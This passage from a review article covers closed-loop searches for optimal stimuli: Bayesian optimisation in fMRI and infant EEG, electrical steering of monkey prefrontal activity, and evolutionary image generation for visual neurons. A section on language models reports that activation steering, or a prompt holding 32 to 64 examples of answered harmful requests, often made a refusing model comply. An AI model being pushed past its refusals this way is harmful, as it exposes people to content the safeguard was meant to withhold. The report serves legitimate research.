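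In seven sessions with a 96-electrode array, Adept's pictures raised the mean response by 19.5% compared with randomly chosen ones. They also spread the responses more widely along the five directions in which responses varied most. The network's predictions had a correlation below 0.25 with the actual scores, well below the correlation of about 0.5 that Cowley and colleagues got when they predicted one day's scores from V4 responses recorded on another day.

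The monkey experiment compared the population score only with random choice, so it doesn't show that the score works better than targeting single neurons. The evidence on that comes from a simulation with an artificial network in place of the brain. Optimising 50 of the network's units in turn, with 40 pictures each, produced weaker and less varied responses across the population than using the population score. Removing the distance term from the score reduced the variety but left the mean response about the same, while removing the other term lowered the mean.

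### Steering a population to an exact point

Two studies have tried to bring recorded populations to an exact point. Both change the electrical stimulation of the brain tissue itself, not a picture or sound, so x stands for the set of electrodes that deliver current. Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2024), in *MiSO*, stimulated and recorded from the prefrontal cortex of a monkey. Matching the spike counts on every electrode would be hopeless, so they summarised the activity with factor analysis, which finds a few directions that capture how neurons vary together. Two of the four resulting numbers, z₁ and z₂, served as the target, with the score

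s = −(|z₁ − t₁| + |z₂ − t₂|).

Choosing two of 96 electrodes gives 4,560 patterns, and trying each three times would take more than 30 sessions. The researchers therefore had to combine data from different days, even though the recorded signals drift between sessions. They rotated each day's directions to match those of a reference day, then trained one network on 2,122 trials from five sessions. These trials covered about 30% of the patterns. The network predicted the effects of the rest more accurately than a Gaussian process did, probably because the Gaussian process used a single kernel to describe how patterns resemble each other.

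On 95% of trials, the computer stimulated with the pattern that had the best predicted score, and on the others it used a random one. After each trial, it corrected the prediction for the pattern it had just used. Over three sessions, this brought the activity closer to the target than random stimulation or no stimulation did. The error was also smaller than with single electrodes, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

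The effect of stimulation also depends on what the brain was doing just before. In *OMiSO*, Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2025) found that stimulating the same electrodes led to different states depending on which of two locations a monkey was remembering. In *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in data from two monkeys whose neurons had received pulses of light. The response is therefore a function h(x, z₀) of the stimulation x and the state z₀ before it, so the best x can change from one trial to the next even if the target stays the same.

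OMiSO deals with this by training a network that takes the recent activity and the target as input and rates 20 electrodes. The computer usually stimulates with the five highest-rated electrodes, one of 15,504 possible sets of five. The calculation takes less than 50 milliseconds, and OMiSO updates the network's weights every five trials in response to the results. Over 14 sessions, the errors were smaller than with MiSO (p = 0.01) or with the same network left unchanged during the session (p = 0.05). Using the recent activity without these updates brought no clear benefit (p = 0.3).

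In a brain, an exact target is a small region around a point, because even an ideal choice of electrodes would miss the point itself on most trials. Without stimulation, the monkey's activity varied between trials of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.7, whereas the network's imperfect choice of electrodes accounted for an error of only about 0.13 on the same scale.

### States that no stimulus evokes

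A researcher can write down any list of numbers as a target, but the response always lies in h(X), the set of responses that allowed stimuli can evoke. Firing rates cannot be negative, and those of neurons that share inputs tend to rise and fall together. The number of stimulus parameters also limits h(X). If a stimulus has two parameters and the responses of 100 neurons change smoothly with them, the possible responses form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space lies off the surface.

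Allowing more stimuli can make more states reachable. In the MiSO experiments, the network predicted that two electrodes together could produce states that no single electrode could, and the researchers chose their targets from those states. But if a search ends some distance from an exact target, researchers can't tell from the score whether the search missed a better stimulus or none exists.

A shift in a chosen direction is a less demanding target than an exact point, and researchers have produced such shifts with pictures alone. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) slightly altered photographs to push activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Let u be the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and Δ the change in response when the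 altered photograph replaces the original. The intended effect is u · Δ, and the side effect is the remainder, Δ − (u · Δ)u.

They recorded responses to natural images on one day and fitted a predictive model to about ten recording sites overnight. They used the model to design alterations to new photographs and tested the altered photographs the next day. According to the model, no single alteration worked for every photograph, so each needed its own. In three monkeys, the activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction. This was about two and a half times the side effect, after adjustment for the number of sites.

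Some directions were much easier to reach than others. For the same permitted side effect, the model predicted average shifts of roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on the direction. The real shifts were smaller, but the model ranked the directions largely correctly. Such a model can therefore help experimenters discard targets that are very unlikely to be reached before they start recording. Gaziv and colleagues mostly targeted increases in activity because decreases had been weaker in preliminary work.

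### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

An exact target can also have more than one solution. In the OMiSO experiments, different combinations of electrodes and earlier activity could lead to the same final state. In language models, however, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states (a hidden state is the activation list for one token at one layer), as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. This holds even though some of the models' operations discard information. Normalisation, for example, removes the average and overall scale of an activation list.

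Let r(p; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt p, in a model with weights θ. The theorem says that, with probability one,

p ≠ p′ implies r(p; θ) ≠ r(p′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The probability refers to the random weights with which training starts, not to the choice of prompts. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. It assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps, and that all the functions in the network are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series.

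The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving them the same state, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair coincides is also zero. The result still holds after training, because gradient steps stretch and bend the distribution of weights but cannot concentrate positive probability on a set with no volume.

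A model can be deliberately built to violate this result, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The result also applies only to prompts, not to arbitrary lists of numbers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this distinction by calling language models invertible only if their inputs are actual language.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens there until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position, using gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, whereas testing every possible prompt could take V^T. For ten tokens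 from a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit is 320,000 trials instead of about 10⁴⁵.

On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. An earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none of them. SipIt's advantage comes from having the state at every position, which lets it recover the prompt one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone.

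They looked for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in six models. None of the roughly five billion pairs coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

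Such tests cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, so the general claim rests on the theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions when activations were stored with 8 bits per number, but a few with 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights to 4 bits does not limit the activations to 4 bits.

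### One prompt, none or very many

Different prompts produce different states, but no prompt produces most of the points in activation space, because there are finitely many prompts and a continuum of points. This matters for steering, a technique in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely no prompt produces the steered state, including when the direction is the usual difference between average activations on two sets of prompts.

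SipIt failed at the first token every time it was run on steered states in three small models. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the model's normal behaviour.

The theorem rules out only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt could come close enough for the difference not to matter. One of their experiments suggests that prompts and steering can produce similar behaviour through different states. A model that normally refused harmful requests often complied under steering, and also when the prompt contained 32 to 64 examples of such requests being answered. But as the number of examples grew, the prompted model's activations moved further from the steered ones.

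Matching an exact target state in a language model is therefore an inversion problem with at most one answer. If the target came from a real prompt, a perfect search returns that prompt, which reveals little about what the state has in common with others. Even a paraphrase produces a different state. Image networks are less restrictive because pixel values can vary continuously. If an image contains more numbers than the layer under study, some different images must produce the same activations in that layer.

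A direction v with a threshold c allows far more answers. The activating set consists of all inputs x for which v · h(x) > c. If only one in a million ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000 exceeded the threshold, the set would still contain about 10³⁹ prompts. Requiring two features to be active at once shrinks the set, but it can still be enormous. A researcher can also relax an exact target t by accepting any input with ‖h(x) − t‖ < ε. If ε is very small, only the original prompt qualifies, but increasing it admits other prompts with similar states.

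## Bayesian optimisation experiments on brains

A closed-loop experiment on a brain needs a target that the equipment can score within seconds, because the next stimulus depends on the score. When the method is new, it helps to choose a target whose best stimulus the researchers already know. For their 2016 experiments, Lorenz and colleagues chose the difference in activity between an occipital region that responds strongly to natural scenes and a temporal region that responds strongly to speech. A clear film without sound should produce the largest difference, so the researchers could check whether the search found it.

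### A search with a known answer

They made ten versions of a street film, from a black screen to the full film, by changing its size, speed, colour and sharpness and adding visual noise. The sound ranged in ten steps from silence to a clearly spoken sentence. Combining the two scales gave a grid of 100 stimuli. Each stimulus lasted ten seconds, followed by ten seconds of black screen.

Study 1 used stochastic approximation, a gradient-free method that is simpler than Bayesian optimisation. It presents two stimuli, compares the responses, estimates which direction on the grid raises the score and moves that way. It keeps no surrogate, so each estimate is made without using the earlier ones. Seven volunteers completed two runs each, one for the original target and one for its reverse. The best stimulus for the reverse target should be clear speech with a black screen. A run ended when the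 algorithm settled on the same combination three times in a row, or after ten minutes.

In 11 of the 14 runs, the algorithm settled on the expected combination after 4 to 13 comparisons of 40 seconds each. One run ended three steps away from it, and two did not settle in time. When the researchers shuffled the measured scores 10,000 times, convergence was rarely this quick (p = 0.008). But the expected combinations were easy to find because they lay in corners of the grid, and a search that always moves towards a clearer film and less sound has to end in the correct corner.

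For Study 2, Lorenz and colleagues moved the optimal stimulus to the centre of the grid by mirroring both scales. The film went from a black screen to full clarity and back, and the sound went from speech to silence and back, which gave 19 × 19 = 361 positions. They also switched to Bayesian optimisation because they wanted to map the whole response surface as well as find its peak. Each run began with five random stimuli and used expected improvement to choose the rest. A run had 19 presentations, covered 5.26% of the grid and took 6.3 minutes.

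Across five new volunteers, the estimated optimum lay on average 1.48 grid steps from the expected one, compared with about seven for a random guess. The researchers combined all of each volunteer's runs before estimating the optimum, so this average does not show the accuracy of a single 6.3-minute run. Four volunteers completed four runs, a total of 76 presentations each, and the fifth completed only one because the scanner failed.

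For the group as a whole, one run per volunteer was enough. When the researchers pooled only each volunteer's first run, the optimum lay one step from the expected position, and the resulting map correlated at 0.92 with the map from all 323 presentations. Pooling works here because people respond to films and speech in much the same way. It would be misleading for a target on which people differ.

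### Noise and boredom

Lorenz and colleagues tested how much noise the method tolerates by simulating searches on an artificial response surface with one smooth peak in the centre of the grid. They varied the contrast-to-noise ratio, which is the average size of the score divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and ran 100 searches at each of ten levels. Published fMRI studies report ratios of about 0.5 to 1.8.

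At ratios above 0.8, the search located the peak accurately after 12 to 20 measurements, and further measurements added little. At a ratio of 0.3, the estimated peak was still about three steps off after 50 measurements, which took about 16 minutes of scanning. At 0.1, the search failed. Films and speech produce large responses, but the researchers expect lower ratios when comparing similar mental tasks.

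The volunteers' ratios ranged from 0.49 to 1.60. These values are only roughly comparable with the simulated ones, because the researchers divided by the variation of the brain signal over time, not by the error in the score. Among the volunteers who completed all four runs, the one with the lowest ratio (0.73) also had the least clearly defined peak.

The simulations used a constant noise level and a fixed true score for each stimulus, but real volunteers are less consistent. Their first two runs ended closer to the expected optimum than their last two, which Lorenz and colleagues tentatively attribute to habituation, tiredness or boredom. For one volunteer, adding the last two runs made the combined estimate worse. The surrogate has no time variable, so if responses weaken during a session, a low late score reduces its estimate for whichever stimulus was on the screen.

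Habituation is a particular problem when the stopping rule requires repeating a stimulus. In a small test with infants, da Costa, Haartsen and colleagues (2021, *Neuroadaptive electroencephalography*) stopped the search once the algorithm had chosen the same face three times in a row. The 12 faces formed a series from the infant's mother to a stranger. The researchers made the intermediate faces with an image generator, a network that draws a picture from a list of numbers, by moving in equal steps from the mother's numbers to the stranger's. The target was a strong Nc response, a negative wave in the EEG between 300 and 800 milliseconds after a picture appears. Earlier studies had found this response to be larger for the mother's face.

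In all four infants, the surrogate predicted the strongest response for the mother's face, after 8.25 blocks on average. Each block showed one face 12 times. This is weaker evidence for the search than it seems, because every session began with the mother's face, followed by the stranger's, so the algorithm only had to keep ranking highest a face it had already tested.

One infant's response weakened with repetition and altered the surrogate, so the researchers used the version from before the change. They could justify this because they knew which answer to expect. With an unknown target, it would be hard to tell whether the infant was bored or the surrogate was correcting an early error. A researcher also inspected the EEG after each block and decided whether to continue, repeat the block or stop. Da Costa and colleagues argue that fixing the target and the analysis in advance stops researchers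 from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. That is true of how the score is calculated, but researchers could still choose which blocks to repeat.

Longer searches may also lose more participants. In the experiment with an actor's gaze and voice, Throm and colleagues lost 2 of 14 infants when the search favoured exploitation and 18 of 43 when it favoured exploration. All but one of the infants who finished the exploratory search needed the full 15 blocks. But length does not explain all the losses, since a program error caused six of the 18, and the lost sessions ended after only 5.5 blocks on average.

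### Delay and drift

Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to neural activity, so an fMRI scanner cannot score a stimulus immediately. Lorenz and colleagues therefore fitted the expected time course of the blood-flow response to 20 seconds of signal, ten during the stimulus and ten after it. The delay limits how many measurements fit into a session. For mental tasks that need instructions and half a minute of practice, one score takes about a minute.

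The signal also drifts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, such as slow changes in the scanner or head movements. Drift that raises the signal late in a run would inflate the measured response to stimuli presented then, and an adaptive search tends to present its highest-scoring stimuli late. The 2016 experiments removed slow changes with a moving average. The newer *AutoNeuro* (Sherwood, Haydock and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fits the response to each task together with several unwanted influences, including a curve for slow drift, six measures of head movement, and the average signals from the brain's white matter and fluid, where the task should have little effect.

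The program repeats this fit after every block, using all the data so far. Earlier scores can therefore change during the run, and a task that looked excellent after five blocks may look ordinary after fifteen. Refitting makes the scores more accurate, but the algorithm has already used the earlier scores to choose several tasks.

In the zebrafish experiments by Draelos and colleagues, the fish could slowly drift up or down under the microscope, which would bring different neurons into view. Every ten minutes, the software paused the stimuli, took images at five depths within six micrometres of the current one, and moved to the depth that best matched the original image. This kept the same layer of neurons in view for more than three hours. It does not correct for neurons that respond less to a pattern after it has been shown many times.

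### Deciding which stimuli are neighbours

The kernel depends on the distances between stimuli, so the experimenter's arrangement of them determines what the algorithm can infer from each measurement. Mental tasks have no physical scale to order them by. Lorenz and colleagues suggested arranging tasks by how people perform on them or by the brain activity reported in earlier studies. To support using behaviour, they cited an analysis of 12 tasks in 44,600 people, which found two main components of performance. Scans of 16 volunteers doing the same tasks revealed two brain networks that divided the tasks in a similar way.

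In a later experiment, *Dissociating frontoparietal brain networks with neuroadaptive Bayesian optimization*, Lorenz, Violante and colleagues (2018) aimed to separate a dorsal (upper) and a ventral (lower) frontoparietal network, two sets of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that many demanding tasks activate together. The score was the dorsal network's activity minus the ventral network's. They placed 16 tasks on a plane according to each task's probability of recruiting the dorsal network and its probability of recruiting the ventral one. These probabilities came from a meta-analysis of 10,449 experimental comparisons from earlier brain studies.

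Ten volunteers performed 20 blocks per run, and most completed two runs. According to the meta-analysis, the best tasks should have been calculation and the Wisconsin Card Sorting task, in which the sorting rule keeps changing, but the algorithm most often chose the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, and a deductive reasoning task. Each of these two accounted for more than 30% of its choices, and no other task for more than about 10%.

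This result raises a question about the layout of the tasks, because the coordinates came from the meta-analysis whose prediction had failed. That failure does not necessarily undermine the search, since the kernel uses the distances between tasks, not their predicted ranking. Neighbouring tasks may produce similar contrasts even if the meta-analysis is wrong about which contrast is largest. Lorenz and colleagues report that the arrangement of the tasks could not explain the result. Another weakness is that they fixed every task at medium difficulty, and a task that performed poorly at that level might have done better at another.

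In a second experiment with ten other volunteers, the researchers varied the difficulty of the two best tasks. Difficulty had a natural scale, with 16 levels for reasoning and two to nine moves for the puzzle. The algorithm most often chose levels 13 to 15 and puzzles of six or seven moves. Difficulty alone probably does not explain the contrast between the two networks, because another demanding task, dividing attention between sounds, activated the ventral network more than the dorsal one. For the first three volunteers, the search stayed too close to the settings that had scored well early on. The researchers then changed the reference score in expected improvement from the highest predicted value to the highest observed value, which made the search explore more.

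Neither experiment could identify the best tasks for the reverse contrast, ventral minus dorsal, because the algorithm had rarely sampled the part of the plane where those tasks were likely to be. A third experiment therefore ran separate searches for the two networks, comparing each with the average of three other frontoparietal networks. The best tasks for the dorsal network now included card sorting as well as planning and reasoning. The ventral network's best tasks included withholding a response, imagining a movement and listening passively, which have no obvious mental process in common. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a network's whole profile across tasks identifies it better than any single task does. This matters for reverse inference because a label such as "response inhibition" would describe only one part of the ventral network's profile.

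When the meta-analysis lacks some of the tasks, researchers can measure the similarities themselves. *A Bayesian optimization approach for rapidly mapping residual network function in stroke* (Lorenz, Johal and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of people with lasting language problems after a stroke. Three of its seven tasks were missing from the meta-analysis, so the researchers scanned eight healthy volunteers and used the results to order the tasks along one axis. The other axis had three levels of difficulty, which gave 21 conditions.

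The eight volunteers were 28 years old on average, while the patients were 59 and had damage to the left side of the brain. Two neighbouring tasks that produce similar activity in a healthy young brain could produce very different activity after a stroke that disrupts only one of them. From a measurement of one task, the surrogate would then predict the wrong activity for the other, and the resulting map would look more like a healthy person's than it should. More measurements can correct this error, but each patient completed only 16 blocks per run.

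Throm and colleagues based their layout on theory. Their voice axis ran from the least to the most communicative sounds: a noisy toy, coughs and yawns, adult speech, and infant-directed speech. The gaze axis had uneven steps, with the actor looking 90, 45, 5 or 0 degrees away from the infant. If an infant responds to eye contact but not to small differences in angle, the response may jump between 5 and 0 degrees, although these are neighbours on the grid. In the infant-directed condition, the actor also responded to what the infant was doing, so the words and timing at the same grid position could vary between presentations.

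For the zebrafish, the layout followed the physical stimulus. The 24 directions of motion for each eye were 15 degrees apart, and neighbouring directions were neighbours on the grid. However, on a grid numbered from 0 to 23, 0 and 345 degrees lie at opposite ends, although they are only 15 degrees apart. Draelos and colleagues allowed for this when they measured the error of the search, but the kernel they describe is an ordinary Gaussian, so a measurement at one end of the grid provides no information about the other.

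### Individual differences or unreliable searches

If the search ends in different places for different people, their brains may differ, or the search may be unreliable. Repeating the search in the same person helps to distinguish these explanations. Lorenz and colleagues did this in the stroke study, starting the second run without any data from the first. The score was the activity of a frontoparietal network minus that of the default mode network, a set of regions that is usually less active during demanding tasks. Earlier work had linked this difference to language performance in similar patients.

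Among 14 healthy controls of about the same age, the two maps from each person had a median rank correlation of 0.91. Among the 11 patients, the median was 0.71, with much more variation between individuals. The study started with 14 patients, but the researchers excluded three because distress or fatigue cut their second run short.

On average, patients and controls had similar maps. The largest contrasts came from judging the meaning of words, calculating and memorising, mostly at the highest difficulty. Individual controls' maps closely resembled one another, but patients' maps differed more from each other than from those of the controls. A clustering algorithm placed 11 of the 14 controls in one dense group, with only two patients. A task chosen for the average patient would therefore suit few patients, which is the researchers' main argument for searching separately in each person.

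Some of the differences between patients may be measurement error, because less reliable maps resemble each other less. Lorenz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much scores varied when a person repeated a task, but with so few people, they could rule out only differences larger than 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. There is some evidence that the differences between patients are real, since the main dimension along which the maps varied was correlated with accuracy on the tasks in the scanner (r = −0.40 across all 25 people).

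The infant experiment provides weaker evidence of individual differences. The score was relative theta power, the share of the EEG signal at 3 to 6 cycles per second, which researchers use as a sign of attention. In theory, infants should attend most to an actor who looks straight at them and uses infant-directed speech, but only five of the 37 infants who finished had their optimum in that quarter of the grid. The other quarters had 10, 10 and 12 infants, and the four counts did not differ significantly.

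The infants' optima were spread roughly evenly. Throm and colleagues suggest this is because infants prefer different kinds of social contact, but an algorithm that chose each optimum at random would produce a similar spread. They did find that an infant's optimum was related to its social skills and its parent's mood, but the p-values were between 0.034 and 0.048 and came from several tests. Unlike the stroke patients, none of the infants repeated the search.

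The third frontoparietal experiment had a similar problem. The best tasks varied more between volunteers than in the first experiment, and Lorenz and colleagues consider several explanations. Averaging over three networks made the contrast smaller and so more sensitive to noise. The algorithm may also have settled on the first good task it found, when a longer search would have found the same good tasks in everyone. Or the volunteers may really have differed. With 15 blocks per run and ten volunteers, the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

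### How much time the search saves

The usual argument for a closed loop is its efficiency, which depends on the alternative. The simplest alternative is to present every stimulus once. The table compares how long a search takes with how long this complete pass would take, calculated from each experiment's time per presentation.

| Experiment | Positions in the space | Presentations per search | Duration of search | Duration of complete pass |
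|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound, Study 2 | 361 | 19 | 6.3 min | 120 min |
| Frontoparietal networks, first experiment | 16 | 20 | 20.7 min | 16.5 min |
| Stroke | 21 | 16 | 14.2 min | 18.5 min |
| Zebrafish | 576 | about 15 | about 4 min | 144 min |

In the frontoparietal experiment, testing every task once would have taken less time than the search. Lorenz and colleagues describe searching such a large task space as intractable with standard methods, which is hard to reconcile with a list of 16 tasks. The closed loop used most of its blocks on the leading candidates, so it could estimate their scores more precisely than a single pass would. In the stroke study, the search saved about four minutes per run, which matters for patients who tire easily. However, the two runs together included 32 blocks, enough to present all 21 conditions and repeat 11 of them.

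The two-hour figure for a complete pass in the film experiment is also misleading. If the mirrored halves of each scale repeated the same ten levels, as the description implies, the 361 positions contained only 100 different stimuli. Presenting each of those once would take 33 minutes, still about five times as long as one run. But the larger grid did make the search harder, because the algorithm had no information about the symmetry and had to treat the copies as separate stimuli.

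The zebrafish experiments are the best evidence of efficiency, because the stimulus space was large and the researchers did not know the neurons' preferred stimuli in advance. Draelos and colleagues began with eight patterns that moved in the same direction for both eyes. They then used an upper confidence bound to select patterns for one neuron at a time, until the highest expected improvement fell below 0.01 or the neuron reached the limit of 30 patterns. Since the microscope recorded all the neurons in view at once, each pattern also provided data about the others. On average, 15 patterns were enough to find the preferred stimuli of 300 neurons.

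In the search, neurons in the pretectum mostly preferred the same direction of motion in both eyes, while many in the optic tectum preferred a different direction in each eye, as with converging stripes. The algorithm therefore tested more unequal pairs in the optic tectum.

To check the results, the researchers also presented a reduced grid of 144 combinations and fitted a Gaussian process to all the data. The search had found the same peak for 93% of the neurons, and most of the errors were in neurons with several peaks. This is a stronger test than recovering an expected answer. However, both estimates used a Gaussian process, so they could share errors from its assumption of smoothness. The reduced grid could also miss a narrow peak between its points.

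The researchers' comparison with a ten-hour experiment overstates the time saved, because they assumed three 20-second presentations of each pattern, while the adaptive experiment used 15 seconds per pattern and did not systematically repeat them. Presenting the complete grid once at 15 seconds per pattern would take 2.4 hours. The search still needed only about one thirty-eighth as many presentations as that, a much larger reduction than in any of the fMRI experiments.

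A complete grid is also an easy baseline to beat, because the surrogate can predict responses to untested stimuli. A fairer comparison would present the same number of stimuli, chosen at random, and then fit the same Gaussian process. Any remaining advantage would come from choosing stimuli adaptively. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that random stimuli and a later analysis could suffice for a space as simple as the one in Study 1, but they expect adaptive choice to matter more in spaces with many dimensions or several peaks. However, their experiments on people had at most two dimensions, and the surface in the film experiment had a single broad peak.

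### Software for closed-loop fMRI

Closed-loop fMRI remains rare partly because each laboratory has had to build its own system. Several free programs analyse scans in real time, but most are designed for neurofeedback, in which volunteers see their own brain activity and try to change it. In April 2026, Sherwood and colleagues released AutoNeuro as the first open-source program to run the whole loop for fMRI, from receiving the images to choosing the next task. The experimenter designs every block beforehand and gives it a position in the search space. The program then processes the images, calculates the score, updates the surrogate and presents the next block.

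Sherwood and colleagues demonstrated the program with graded versions of a flickering checkerboard and a finger-tapping task, which reliably activate the visual and motor cortex. As in the 2016 experiments, the researchers knew roughly where the answer should lie, so the demonstration mainly tested the software. The program can also replay old scans at their original speed, which lets researchers test the analysis without a volunteer. Replay cannot test the search, because the old scans contain no responses to other tasks the algorithm might choose. Users can replace the part of the program that selects tasks, so a laboratory could compare Bayesian optimisation with random selection using the same volunteers, tasks and analysis.

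## Searching large image spaces with evolutionary algorithms and predictive models of neurons

Before each search on volunteers, the researchers arranged at most a few hundred stimuli along one or two axes. This works if they know which properties of a stimulus matter, but nobody knows that in advance for neurons in the later stages of the visual system. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These pictures have nothing obvious in common, so a hand-made grid would put them far apart or leave some of them out.

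An experiment cannot test every possible picture. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ pictures. Nearly all of them look like static. Photographs are a much smaller set, but a typical experiment shows an animal only 100 to 10,000 of them. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, used units in image-recognition networks to estimate what such an experiment misses. The best of 100 to 10,000 photographs activated a unit much less than the best of 1.4 million did.

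### An image generator as the search space

Ponce and colleagues searched the codes of an image generator instead. Their generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the generator code, into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Its makers had trained it on more than a million photographs to redraw each one from the activations that the photograph produced in a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. If G(z) is the picture drawn from code z, the task is to find

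z⋆ = arg max s(h(G(z))), over all codes z.

A picture of this size has 196,608 pixel values, 48 times as many numbers as the code, but even the code has far too many numbers for a grid search. The generator helps mainly because changing the code alters shapes, colours and textures, while changing pixels at random mostly adds speckle.

Xiao and Kreiman tested how much this matters by running the same search on network units with different generators and directly on pixel values. The pixel search did badly for most of the layers they tried, and did about as well as the generators only in an early layer, whose units respond to simple local patterns. Most of the generators trained on middle or late layers performed about equally well, even on units from a network with a different architecture. An experimenter therefore probably doesn't need a generator designed for each neuron.

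The generator also limits the search to pictures it can draw. Ponce and colleagues checked that theirs could roughly reproduce a Monet painting, a photograph of Neptune and other pictures unlike its training data. Its pictures repeatedly contained an artifact, a patch with a characteristic shape to the right of centre. The patch also appeared in simulated searches, so it gave no information about the neurons.

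### The evolutionary loop, step by step

The method of Ponce and colleagues, XDream, combines the generator with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search that mixes the numbers of two "parent" codes to make a new one. One round of the loop works as follows:

1. The generator draws 40 pictures from 40 codes. In the first round these are blurry grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a fixed point while a screen shows each picture once, for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds.
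3. The computer counts the neuron's spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears and subtracts the background activity.
4. It keeps the ten codes with the highest scores unchanged and makes 30 new ones. Each new code takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other.
5. It changes each number in a new code with a probability of 0.25, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.75. Then the next round begins.

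The probability of choosing picture i as a parent is

exp(qᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/2),

where qᵢ is its score in standard deviations above the average of its generation. A picture with q = 2 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. This is fairly mild selection, which suits scores that come from a single noisy presentation. The screen also shows the ten surviving pictures again in the next round, so a picture that scored well by luck will probably drop out.

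Unlike Bayesian optimisation, the algorithm has no surrogate model. It discards earlier scores and works only from the current 40 codes, so each round is quick to compute, but the search needs many image presentations. A session lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 generated pictures.

### Results in the macaque visual cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys. In 45 of them, the response to the generated pictures changed significantly over the session, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The researchers mixed in an equal number of fixed reference pictures, such as faces, places and line drawings. Responses to these stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the increase did not come from a general rise in the neurons' activity.

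The strongest responses to generated and reference pictures differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches. The generated picture produced the stronger response in 24 of these. In the one exception, the site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of an animal caretaker wearing a mask and gown. The remaining 21 searches showed no significant difference.

For one neuron, three searches on different days each ended with a picture of a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Out of 2,550 photographs, five of the ten that activated this neuron most showed the head and torso of a monkey. The photographs suggest that the neuron responds to monkeys, but the generated pictures show that these colours and shapes are enough to activate it without a recognisable monkey.

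The three pictures were similar but not identical. Noise in the responses, the algorithm's random choices and the neuron's tolerance for small changes could each explain the differences. Ponce and colleagues do not claim to have found the best possible stimulus, and they doubt that a neuron must have only one.

They also tested the method in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The researchers measured these preferences separately with striped patterns so that they could check the search results. In six searches in a seventh monkey, the angles in the generated pictures had an average correlation of 0.59 with the neurons' measured preferences, compared with about zero after shuffling. The generated pictures also helped predict responses to photographs, which the search had not produced. Photographs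 whose AlexNet activations were closest to those of a generated picture evoked stronger responses than more distant ones.

The same loop worked when the score was the average activity of up to 32 recording sites. In three monkeys, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites increased their firing. Many sites can therefore be unaffected even when the average is high, especially if they respond most strongly to different pictures.

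Xiao and Kreiman tested the method much more widely on artificial networks, using 100 units from each of four layers in seven networks and 10,000 image presentations per search. For the great majority of units, the final picture produced a higher activation than any of the 1.4 million photographs. For one unit, the activation reached 72, compared with 41 for the best photograph. Final activations varied by less than 10% across ten random starting populations. Starting from a unit's best photographs instead of its worst helped in later layers but not in an early one, so 10,000 presentations were probably too few to reach the maximum in the later layers.

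### Comparing twelve optimisers

The genetic algorithm was a traditional choice, and nobody had compared it thoroughly with newer methods on this task. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, did so under realistic limits. A session with a monkey usually allows 1,000 to 3,000 presentations, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in the code. They used the same type of generator and began with network units, to which they added noise:

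noisy response = max(0, (1 + αε) × response).

Here ε is a standard Gaussian variable and α is 0, 0.2 or 0.5. The noise grows with the response, as it does in neurons.

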